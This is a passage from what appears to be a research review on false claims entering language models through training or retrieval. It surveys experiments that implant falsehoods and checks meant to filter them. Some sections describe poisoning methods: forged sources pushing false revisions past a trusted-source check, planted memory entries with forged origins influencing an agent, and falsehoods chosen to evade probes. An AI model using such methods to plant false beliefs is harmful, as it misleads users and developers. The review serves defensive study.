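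Slocum and colleagues tested whether implanted falsehoods leave a trace by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They then trained linear probes on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing true updates with false revisions inside a model. The most news-like falsehoods passed as true, so a developer who trains on everything and hopes to find the falsehoods afterwards would probably miss the ones that matter most here.

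### Repetition, consistency and sources

Implanted claims in this experiment usually began to affect answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new documents throughout, even though a copy adds no evidence according to the theory of testimony.

Models' belief in the claims hardly changed when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Consistency between documents mattered much more, which fits Krestnikov's finding that errors following a single rule compete best with the truth. However, every document about a claim supported it, so the experiment didn't test how models handle conflicting sources. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that models can learn to give more weight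 to sources that look reliable. A fair test would include good and bad sources that disagree on the same question.

Across several model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the false claims were at least as firmly established in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question may not use that answer elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game called Guess the Capital. They trained one copy of each model on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another copy on the same text with the true capitals. Neither copy was trained on the game.

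Each round has eight cards with city names, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed program then picks the card that best fits the answers. The sets of cities overlap so that the program still finds the right card if one answer is wrong. The table shows the results after 1,000 statements about each capital.

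| Model | False answer to direct questions, after false training | False card, after true → false training | Correct card, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
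| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across the study's eight models, the false answer won 95.8% to 100% of the direct comparisons, but false training made the models choose the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The program's error correction hides some, but not most, of the effect. On single questions that distinguished between the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side 42% of the time after false training and 27% to 29% after true training.

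Accuracy often fell by more than the increase in false cards. A falsehood the model has learned can cause an error that looks unrelated to it. For example, if a model answers some questions as though the capital were Paris and others as though it were Berlin, the best match may be a third city.

These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used false claims in a wide range of reasoning. The variety of the training text may explain much of the difference. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions but made a claim affect other reasoning much more. The statements about capitals followed a few templates, so the models may have learned little more than how to complete those sentences. A rumour discussed in many kinds of text would probably have wider effects.

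Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim that had circulated outside the experiment. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained three copies of a Qwen3.5 model on text in which the false posts made up 1.76% of the total, then asked the models general questions about the fires.

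The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. In a further experiment that varied the number and the wording separately, posts that used the phrase "arrests for arson" with the correct number, 24, led to the false story in 58% of answers. Posts that gave 183 but described the charges correctly never did. A test that searched answers for the false number would therefore miss many cases in which the model had learned the false story.

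### Undoing the damage

Later training may not remove false claims that a model has already learned. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the number of prompts on which the model gave the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after further training that left out the disputed capitals.

Training on the true statements restored correct direct answers, but not always correct decisions. In one set of runs, false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, yet they chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The corrected models rarely chose the false capital, so the falsehood had mostly gone, but they could no longer answer the game's yes-or-no questions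 sensibly.

The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web. In that case, correction lowered game accuracy from 88.8% to 82.7%. Both results come from a few runs of one model, and in other models the extra training also harmed copies that had seen only true statements. Still, a developer should test more than the corrected answer before deciding that a repair is complete.

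### Damage to other facts

Zhang and colleagues studied how changing one fact affects others. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikidata in which facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They called a fact popular if many other facts had the same answer. For each test they replaced one true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and trained a model on questions and answers that included it. They then retested facts from one to five steps away that the model had previously known:

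flip rate = facts now answered wrongly / facts answered correctly before

The overall flip rate ranged from 21% for Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) to 52% for Qwen3.5 (9 billion). In all four models, popular facts were more likely to flip than rare ones. Similar names explained little of this, since fewer than 1% of pairs had closely matching names.

Changing a popular fact generally did more damage than changing a rare one, but the evidence is less consistent. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5. Yet in a smaller test of that model, with ten changed facts in each group, the flip rate was higher after changes to rare facts (85.1%) than after changes to popular ones (80.5%).

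Much of the damage may not have spread through the connections between facts. In the same test, the flip rate across all the groups was 94% one step from the changed fact and 75% five steps away, where the facts have little to do with it. Zhang and colleagues used 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage, but they did not train a comparison model on true answers in the same way.

Comparing a model trained on false claims with one trained on text without them can change the conclusion about what caused the damage. In Tian and Rizoiu's study, Qwen3.5 scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training on false claims about capital cities. A copy trained on true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could be due to chance. Churina and colleagues blamed false text for a drop in common-sense reasoning, but their 3-billion-parameter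 model lost about as much after similar training on text without falsehoods. However, Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river. A version trained on many claims, each stated in the prompt, kept most of this ability.

### Why connections raise the stakes

A false revision matters more when many other answers depend on the fact. If a model learns the false claim that Sanchez is president of Peru, it may also give wrong answers about who appoints the ministers, commands the armed forces and represents the country at summits. A false name for the mayor of a small village would affect far fewer questions.

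For a true update, a developer wants this same spread. A model that learns of Fujimori's inauguration should change its answers to all those questions but keep its answers about Peru's capital and its earlier presidents. Current methods do not reliably do both. Zhang and colleagues' training changed many answers that should have stayed the same, and the edits in Hase and colleagues' artificial world almost never led to the right change in a related answer. Varied documents helped the false claims in Slocum's experiments spread to their consequences, and they should help true updates spread too. A developer who improves the spread of new knowledge therefore also needs to filter claims more carefully before training.

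The number of answers that depend on a claim does not necessarily change how much evidence the claim needs. Suppose 20 other answers depend on who holds an office. Absorbing a false name and missing a true change then each do about 21 times as much harm. If absorbing a falsehood remains ten times as harmful as missing an update, the claim must still be about 91% likely to be true before the model should absorb it. But much more is at stake in total, which justifies more effort to check these claims.

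Zhang and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by penalising changes in the model's output on a small set of popular facts. This lowered Qwen3.5's average flip rate from 80% to 68%, compared with 75% when they chose the protected facts at random. The penalty preserves the original answers whether or not they are still true, so a developer would have to keep any fact that may have changed, such as who is president, out of the protected set.

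## Experiments with checks that decide what a model may learn

Ordinary training can teach a model false claims as well as true ones, and the damage is hard to find and repair. Several groups have therefore tried to check claims before a model learns them. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich tested five checks on a stream of claims that mixed new facts, true updates and falsehoods.

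### The stream and the five checks

Their main model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and they repeated the key tests on two models with 3 billion. Each model learned by adjusting LoRA weights, which a program can restore to an earlier state if an update goes wrong. In the fullest version of the test, the stream contained 671 different one-sentence claims.

| Kind of claim | Number |
|---|---|
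| True facts about invented people, such as a profession | 400 |
| False claims about invented people | about 85 |
| False revisions of real facts that the model knew | about 85 |
| True updates of real facts that the model knew | 100 |

The real facts came from CounterFact, a dataset for testing model editing that pairs each true answer with a false alternative. For a false revision, the stream stated the false alternative. For a true update, the researchers stated the false alternative to a different CounterFact fact and declared it now true.

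A program processed the claims in groups of 16 and could apply any of these checks:

- **Surprise.** The program skips claims that the model already predicts. Surprise is the average loss per token of the claimed answer, and a claim needs a surprise above 1 to be worth learning.
- **Conflict with the original model.** The program compares the claim with the answer that the original model would give, and holds the claim back if it is far less probable.
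- **A judge.** A second model reads the claim, along with a sentence from a trusted source if there is one, and answers "true" or "false".
- **A regression test.** After each round of training, the program retests unrelated facts and undoes the round if the model has lost too much.
- **A trusted source.** If a source states the same answer as a claim held back for conflict, the program accepts the claim without asking the judge.

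The second check uses the difference

gap = surprise(claimed answer) − surprise(model's own answer)

and holds the claim back if the gap is 6 or more. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.001, the gap is 6.8, so the program would hold the new answer back. Both terms come from the model as it was before any of this training. In a pilot, Metales and Grabenheinrich had used the model in its current state, but it became overconfident about patterns it had just learned and held back 46% of the true claims.

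### Surprise and side effects

Choosing text by surprise comes from research on forgetting. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) used it to decide which old examples a model should rehearse while learning new tasks, such as classifying reviews and news articles. They reasoned that examples with a high loss are easy to forget and have the most effect on training. When there were many tasks, the method improved accuracy by up to 5 percentage points over earlier methods. But the examples came from established datasets, so the surprising ones were probably just difficult, whereas a surprising example in an untrusted stream may be false.

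Metales and Grabenheinrich used a simplified version of this method to choose what to learn. They counted a false revision as absorbed if the model afterwards gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. When claims were chosen by surprise, the model absorbed 99% to 100% of the false revisions and 68% to 86% of the false claims about invented people. When a control chose the same number of claims from each group at random, the model absorbed 88.9% of the false revisions. Choosing by surprise did worse because a false answer to a question the model can answer is always surprising, so the program never skips it. For the same reason, the model learned 99% of the true updates.

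The regression test also has its roots in work on forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) measures how much each update lowers a model's accuracy or confidence, or shifts its output, and shrinks or rejects updates that exceed a limit. Metales and Grabenheinrich built a statistical version using 200 known facts that were not in the stream. For each fact, they measured the amount *d* by which the true answer's lead over a false one had shrunk, in log-probability per token. Their score was

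score = (0.203 / σ²) × sum of (d − 0.446 − 0.203/2)

where σ² is the variance of *d*. The figure 0.446 is near the top of the range they saw when training on true claims alone, and 0.203 is the additional loss they counted as harmful. A fact therefore raises the score if its lead has shrunk by more than about 0.55. The program undid the round if the score reached 2.77 and kept it if the score fell to −1.56, retesting 25 facts at a time until one of these happened or the facts ran out.

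This test was meant to be the main safeguard, but it did not filter out falsehoods. The table shows the effect of adding the test to simulated judges of different accuracy.

| Accuracy of the judge | False share of the claims learned, without → with the test | New facts learned, without → with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.2% → 22.0% | 60% → 46% |
| 70% | 15.3% → 14.7% | 67% → 40% |
| 80% | 9.8% → 10.2% | 71% → 63% |
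| 90% | 5.3% → 5.3% | 80% → 79% |

Undoing a round discards true and false claims together. A single false claim also barely changed the model's answers about unrelated things, so the test had little to detect. True updates had side effects too. Systems that learned most of the 100 updates kept 91% to 93% of a separate set of known facts, compared with 97% for a system that learned few. Testing facts closely related to each claim might reveal more, but a true update should change some of those answers, so the program would still need a way to determine which changes were right.

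### A gap that detects contradiction

The gap between a claim and the model's own answer looked more promising. It separated false revisions from true facts about invented people with an AUROC of 0.83 in the main model, and 0.82 and 0.78 in the other two. The chosen threshold of 6 held back 76% of the false revisions, but also 27% of the true new facts. Lowering the threshold to 4 raised these figures to 92% and 42%.

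However, the gap separated false revisions from true updates barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53), holding back 77% of the false revisions and 75% of the updates. It also failed to separate true from false claims about invented people (AUROC 0.49), because the model had no earlier answers for the claims to contradict.

The gap gives a good result mostly because it detects whether the model already knows something about the subject. A simpler measure of this, the model's confidence in its own answer, separated false revisions from new facts with an AUROC of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88 in the three models, even though it was calculated without looking at the claim. This worked because the false revisions in this stream were about familiar subjects and the new facts were about invented people.

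Checking the gap first can still save work. It reduced the claims sent to the judge from about 661 per run to 374. However, about 180 claims per run remained on hold even when sources were available for half the claims, and someone would have to review them. The check would also hold back many corrections, because the gap is measured against what the original model learned, including its mistakes.

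### Judges that reject true updates

With a judge in place, the model learned few false claims that the judge had not approved. When a simulated judge was right 90% of the time, the model learned 90% of the true updates. It also came to prefer 18% of the false revisions, although the judge had approved only about 10%. The difference is probably a side effect of the training, which also made the model prefer the false alternative for 7% to 8% of known facts that had never appeared in the stream.

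Real judges accept false claims and reject true ones at different rates. Metales and Grabenheinrich distinguish a judge's safety (how few false claims it accepts) from its coverage (the share of true claims it accepts). They tested two language models as judges, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

| Claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False revision | 5.9% | 4.0% |
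| False claim about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| True update, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| True update, no source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges were safe but had poor coverage, rejecting most true updates even when the prompt included the source and said that it was correct. Without a source, they accepted true updates slightly less often than false revisions, so their approval of an unsourced contradiction was no evidence that it was true.

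In an earlier test without true updates, a third judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved only about 2 of 170 false claims. But it also rejected about 198 of 390 true claims, and nearly all of the rejected ones had no source. With this judge, the model learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% with a perfect judge.

The judges' resistance to updates fits a wider weakness of language models as graders. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave thirteen models a question, an official answer and a response to grade. When they replaced the official answer with a wrong one, which the models were still supposed to grade against, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected responses that matched the replacement. The problem almost disappeared when the official answer agreed with what a model had already learned.

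But some models showed much less of this weakness. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step helped when the replacement was plausible, but on the science questions it made the results worse when the replacement was random.

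Lee and colleagues also found that judges followed the official answer more readily for fast-changing facts than for facts that never change. They suggest that the models have weaker beliefs about the fast-changing ones. For news about who holds an office, a strong judge might therefore accept many more sourced updates than the 30% to 40% in the table. It would probably also accept more falsehoods backed by forged sources, because it can follow a reference without judging whether it is genuine.

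### Adding trusted sources

The source check lets true updates past both the gap and the judge. The next table shows its effect in Metales and Grabenheinrich's stream. The last column gives the harm these rates would produce in the earlier batch of 700 true updates and 300 false revisions, again counting a missed update as 1 unit of harm and an absorbed falsehood as 10.

| System | True updates learned | False revisions absorbed | Harm |
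|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 99% | 100% | 3,007 |
| Simulated judge, 90% accurate | 90% | 18% | 610 |
| Simulated judge and gap | 24% | 7% | 742 |
| The same, with sources for half the claims | 62% | 9% | 536 |
| The same, with sources for all claims | 98% | 11% | 344 |
| phi4 as judge | 19% | 9% | 837 |
| phi4 and gap | 7% | 6% | 831 |
| The same, with sources for half the claims | 47% | 7% | 581 |

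Adding the gap to the simulated judge is worse than never updating the model, which scores 700, because the gap blocks most true updates. With phi4, only the system that accepts sourced claims does better than never updating. But if fewer than about 5% of the contradicting claims were false, training on everything would do less harm than using that system.

No false claim entered through the source check in these runs because the researchers had assumed that false claims would have no matching sources. They then relaxed this assumption. When 10% of the false revisions had a forged source, the number of false claims per 1,000 learned rose from 23 to 35. At 30%, it rose to 65, worse than the 41 for the simulated judge alone, and the model absorbed 29% of the false revisions instead of 8%. If the rise between those two points was steady, the source check stopped being worthwhile when about 14%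 of the false revisions had forged sources.

The earlier formula for evidence shows why. A matching source exists for half of the true updates and 30% of the false revisions, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. This is weak evidence, but the program accepts every claim that has a matching source. When 10% of the false revisions have forged sources, the ratio is 5.

Outdated sources caused missed updates instead. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old answer, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%. Real archives contain many such sources, which is another reason to keep statements dated.

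*Forget to Improve* (2026) found a similar strength and weakness when it tested a check on origins in an AI agent that stores notes instead of changing its weights. The agent gives low priority to memory entries from origins it does not trust. Planted entries never influenced it, even when there were fifteen. When their origins were forged, fifteen planted entries succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 75% for four entries in an unprotected memory. Part of the remaining protection came from detecting entries that read like instructions. This may not help against ordinary misinformation, such as a false report about an election, because it does not read like an instruction.

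Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that no defence works for one common type of continual learning if an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the tasks by any amount. When attacks are rare, comparing each task with others can detect them and limit the damage. Because their analysis treats changes as attacks, the same comparison could also flag a true update that suddenly altered many answers.

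Metales and Grabenheinrich propose, but do not test, keeping new claims in an erasable memory and training on them only after enough independent reports, not counting copies, have confirmed them. They take this standard from the study of hadith, reports about the prophet Muhammad, where scholars accept some reports because so many separate chains of narrators passed them on that collusion is implausible.

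### A result built into the data

The AUROC of 0.53 between false revisions and true updates follows from the design of the experiment. Both groups came from the same set of altered facts and differed only in which ones the researchers had declared true, so no check that uses only the claim could have done much better than chance. The result supports the conclusion that the gap detects contradiction, whether a claim is true or false, but it does not show that true updates and false revisions are as hard to tell apart in real news.

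The researchers never used changeability as a signal. Real updates concern only facts that can change, while false revisions may also concern stable ones. Their data would have hidden the signal's value, because CounterFact includes facts such as a person's native language, so some of the "true updates" could describe changes that do not happen in reality. The probes for changeability suggested that models hold some information about which facts can change.

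A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose again that 200 of the 300 false revisions concern stable facts, and that a system sorts facts into stable and changing ones with 90% accuracy. It rejects any contradiction of a stable fact and sends the rest to the simulated judge. If the sorting errors and the judge's errors are independent, the system misses 133 true updates and absorbs about 20 false revisions, for a total harm of about 331. That is less than half the harm of combining the judge with the gap, and slightly less than that of the system with perfect sources for every claim. With phi4 as the judge, however, total harm would be about 679, hardly better than never updating, because phi4 itself rejects most updates. Like the strict rule discussed earlier, the system would also reject nearly every correction of a stable fact.

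The experiment leaves out other evidence that a real check could use. Each claim was a sentence without a date, a publisher or any other detail, and the judge had nothing else to read except the optional source sentence. The stream also did not distinguish updates from corrections. The researchers did not ask the models about the past, so a system that learned a new officeholder might have forgotten the old one without lowering its score.

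Other simplifications make the results look better than they would be in practice. The false claims were chosen in advance, whereas someone who understands a check can choose falsehoods that pass it. The models also learned less than the main figures suggest. When the researchers reworded the questions, the models gave the newly learned facts in only 39% to 41% of their answers. All three models were small, and increasing the size from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters did not make the gap more useful.

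### Learning which sources to trust

A developer could try to train the model to learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, instead of approving each claim separately. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models already favour sources with a reputation for credibility when invented passages in a prompt disagree, although their stated preferences often differ from their behaviour. In ordinary pretraining, however, documents usually come without source labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that models must then learn to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style.

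An experiment first released in 2023 showed that training can teach a model to learn differently from different sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) gave famous people made-up names and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on short definitions of those names. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags, followed by a made-up name such as "xyz" and the person it stood for, such as "Cleopatra".

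In the first stage of training, the model also saw questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers agreed with the definitions under one tag and disagreed with those under the other, so the first tag marked a reliable source and the second an unreliable one. In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, some with each tag. It then answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned.

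The difference was small. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It was also larger when the tags indicated reliability more consistently. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the difference arises because the model infers a source's reliability from how well its statements fit the other training data.

One result makes it doubtful that the model had simply learned to trust the reliable tag. When the second stage included definitions with a third, unfamiliar tag, the model was better at naming the people in those definitions than the people in definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, although the reliable tag gave better results than the unfamiliar one when they combined the two stages.

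A model that learns more from reliable sources can also absorb their mistakes. When the tags were a very consistent guide to which definitions were true, the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true definitions under the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. A model might similarly absorb a rare error more readily if it came from a newspaper with an excellent record. The experiment did not test updates, because the names were new and the model had no earlier answers to replace.

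### Labelling real documents

Later work added information about sources to the real web pages used in training, mainly to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed each page's web address before its text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens performed as well as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or general quality had no noticeable effect in the same study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more detailed quality scores helped.

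The labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text from a short passage. A model that relies on source labels might therefore be worse at judging unlabeled text.

Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, used labels that come closer to what a developer needs for updates. The labels describe each document's source, type of content and stability, which has four levels ranging from "ephemeral" (such as stock prices) to "evergreen" (such as mathematics). A small language model assigns the labels. In training, they appear before the document, but the loss covers only the document. The model being trained still learns from unreliable text, but it can learn to associate that text with its label.

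They continued training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens and tested it on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions. They also tried different labels before the questions.

| Label before the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Personal website, opinion, ephemeral | 34.8 |
| Reddit, discussion, ephemeral | 35.4 |
| None | 36.6 |
| Official documentation, instructional, long-term | 37.9 |
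| Official list of questions and answers, instructional, long-term | 40.4 |

Scores rise with the reliability of the source, but all three parts of the label changed together, so the source may not be the only cause. The best label also describes a page of questions and answers, which is the test's format. The other reliable label raised the score by only 1.3 points.

The stability label did not clearly help. A model trained without it scored 37.9 on TruthfulQA with no label before the question, compared with 36.6 for the full method. Across all ten tests, the average was 53.3 without the stability label and 53.5 with it. None of the tests asked about recent changes, and the researchers did not add false claims to the training text. A single label for a whole document is also crude, because a document such as a biography mixes stable and changing facts.

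Source labels could still help during an update. A developer who finds that a website has published false claims could label its pages as unreliable instead of removing them all. This would keep the site's true updates in the training data, but KoCo provides no evidence about how many of the false claims the model would still learn.

### Identifying bad edits afterwards

If a false revision gets through, a developer might try to find it by examining the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers to detect which answers model editing had changed. The classifiers used the model's activations and output probabilities, which some editing methods alter in recognisable ways. Such a classifier can detect a change, but it does not distinguish a true update from a false revision.

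In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to identify the type of edit, if any, behind a language model's answer. Their test, KETI, has 1,432 examples in six classes: one of factual updates, four of harmful edits (such as biased or offensive statements), and one of unedited answers. They edited four models with three methods, and the best classifier was wrong 13.82% of the time.

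This error rate is weak evidence of how well a classifier could separate true updates from false revisions, because the classes differ in subject. One factual question is about the position held by the politician Cadwalader Evans, while one example of misinformation is the claim that cheating on taxes is acceptable. A classifier that saw only the question and the model's answer achieved an F-measure of 0.72 to 0.82, so the wording alone contained much of the information needed to tell the classes apart.

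One editing method mostly failed, changing only about 2% of the intended answers in Llama 2, yet a classifier using that model's activations still scored 0.82. The researchers suggest that unsuccessful edits leave traces. A simpler explanation is that the classifier could tell from the activations whether a question was about a politician's career or tax fraud. The classifiers also performed much worse on unedited models, where they mistook ordinary answers for edits.

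The paired test proposed earlier would be harder for such a classifier, because the questions about true and false changes would be the same. The closest existing evidence is discouraging, since the probes Slocum and colleagues trained missed the falsehoods that most resembled news.

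## Comparisons of retraining a model with looking facts up

A developer who cannot reliably check new text before training on it could exclude facts that change over time from the update and rely on retrieval instead. A retrieved document can have a date and a link, and the developer can delete it if it turns out to be false. A fact in the weights has no date or source attached and is hard to remove. But the model can use it in any answer, even when the system did not search, and answering does not require a search and a longer prompt every time.

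### Research papers in the weights and in the prompt

*SCIENCEMETER* (2025) compares the two routes using 5,148 groups of three related papers from ten fields. In each group, one paper came out before the model's cutoff, one came out after it, and a still later one stood in for future research. GPT-4o wrote one claim that each paper supports and one that it does not. The models judged these claims or wrote claims of their own, and an answer counted only if the model was both right and confident. An update had three goals:

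- **Preservation** is the share of claims from old papers that the model still gets right.
- **Acquisition** is the share of previously unknown claims from new papers that it now gets right.
- **Projection** is the same share for the later papers, which it has not seen.

The researchers compared three kinds of training with putting the new paper's abstract in the prompt, and also tried combining the two. In computer science, the best methods averaged 85.9% for preservation, 71.7% for acquisition and 37.7% for projection across two models and two tasks, and no single method was best at all three.

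Whether training or putting the abstract in the prompt worked better depended partly on the size of the model. When judging claims, a 32-billion-parameter model preserved 99% of its knowledge with the abstract in the prompt and about 89% after training. An 8-billion-parameter model preserved more after training, perhaps because small models are more easily distracted by irrelevant text in a prompt. But when the models had to write a claim from a new paper, putting the abstract in the prompt worked better at both sizes. The smaller model succeeded 84% of the time with the abstract, compared with 56% after two of the three kinds of training.

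The researchers supplied the right abstract, so the system did not have to search for it. All the papers were genuine, so the test cannot show whether retraining or looking facts up protects better against false ones.

### Keeping the past while learning the present

*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compared retraining a model with looking facts up, using 513 dated facts from 2024 and 2025, such as changes in company leadership. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A question about several dates might ask for everyone who was the world's richest person at some point in 2024.

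| Method | Before 2024 | One date in 2024–25 | Several dates in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.9% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| ROME, a model-editing method | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| WISE, designed for repeated edits | 46.8% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| Training with LoRA | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Chronos, retrieval that uses dates | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% |

After training, the model could answer questions about most of the individual changes, but it could rarely combine several of them, and it got some questions about earlier years wrong that it had answered correctly before. Editing gave worse results. After a series of edits about the world's richest person, the model edited with WISE answered "Elon Musk" for five different dates in 2024, although Bernard Arnault or Jeff Bezos held the title on three of them.

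Plain retrieval scored low on earlier years because of how the test was designed. The document collection covered only 2024 and 2025, and the prompt restricted the model to those documents. Chronos also lets the model add dated facts from its stored knowledge. When Liu and colleagues removed that step from a version using GPT-4o, its score for earlier years fell from 64% to 6%. A retrieval system should therefore let the model use its stored knowledge of the past.

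Chronos ranks documents by

score = 0.75 × similarity to the question + 0.25 × exp(−*d*/180)

where *d* is the number of days between the document's date and the period in question. Unlike ordinary recency weighting, this favours documents from 2014 when the question is about 2014. However, each fact has the date on which it became true. Someone appointed two years before the date in question gets a time score of only 0.017 out of 1, even if they still hold the office.

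The comparison used 513 short facts, none of them false. It probably favors retrieval, because searching so few facts is much easier than searching the web, and the paper does not mention using replay to protect older knowledge during training.

Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, started from ordinary text instead. They gave models past versions of Wikipedia pages and asked questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. In their method, a model turns the page into entries with a subject, a relation, a value and a date, then answers using only the entries that match the question. The table combines their separate results for questions each model could answer unaided and questions it could not.

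| What the model reads | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 62% |
| The latest version of the whole page | 68% | 71% |
| Passages retrieved from that version | 71% | 85% |
| Dated entries | 87% | 87% |

Dated entries helped the smaller model most, and with them it did as well as the larger one. Reading the whole page helped overall, but it made the larger model get wrong 24% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own.

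This is a practical form of the earlier suggestion to store facts with their dates. It does not protect against false pages, because the model would turn false statements into entries too. The entries also need a source field, so that a developer who withdraws a false page can tell which entries came from it.

### Outdated documents in the index

A search index keeps old documents alongside new ones. To see how much harm the old ones do, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules for *Stale-Document Poisoning*. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

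After reading one outdated document, a Llama model gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions it had answered correctly without any documents, and a Qwen model to 37%. Instructing the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Developers might well give such an instruction to help a model accept true updates, but it also makes the model accept old answers.

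Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates help. They showed four models the same document with two current dates, one from when its advice was still valid and one from after that advice had been replaced. Changing only the date had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model did so in 47 to 50, depending on the format.

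An end date is therefore much more useful than a publication date, but when an article about a new president is published, nobody yet knows when the term will end. Someone has to add the end date later, as Wikidata's editors do, and must know that the change was real. Ranking newer documents higher is easier to automate. It reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, had little effect when they were missing, and could rank the outdated document higher when they were wrong.

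### Telling an old document from a false one

False documents can make retrieval worse than no retrieval. In *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered 42.3% of academic questions correctly from its stored knowledge, 98.6% with accurate documents and 27% with documents containing false answers. By these figures, retrieval would raise overall accuracy unless more than about 79% of questions retrieved false documents. However, the gain from accurate documents is unrealistically large because the researchers made those documents from the test questions and their answers.

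When a system finds conflicting documents, the right response depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts such disagreements into types, including those caused by outdated information and those caused by misinformation. The system should use the newest information when the answer has changed and ignore sources that are wrong.

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested whether models can tell real changes in the world from misinformation. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 70% of 406 search queries correctly. Very few of these involved misinformation, so the researchers took 96 queries whose results agreed and changed one result for each to give a wrong answer. Gemini then reported misinformation for 52% of the altered sets and 3% of the originals.

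That is a likelihood ratio of about 17, compared with about 2 when models judged unfamiliar news articles one at a time, so seeing several documents together evidently helps. But on the day a president takes office, the first report may also be one page that disagrees with nine others, and Khatri and colleagues did not test whether models would mistake such a report for misinformation. Removing the publication dates did not measurably change Gemini's accuracy. The researchers suggest that models recognise outdated pages by their content, including words such as "former".

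### Removing a falsehood from the weights

Deleting a document from an index takes effect at the next search. Removing what a model has learned from the document is much harder, and retraining from scratch without it is too expensive. "Unlearning" methods try to approximate the result of such retraining by changing the existing weights.

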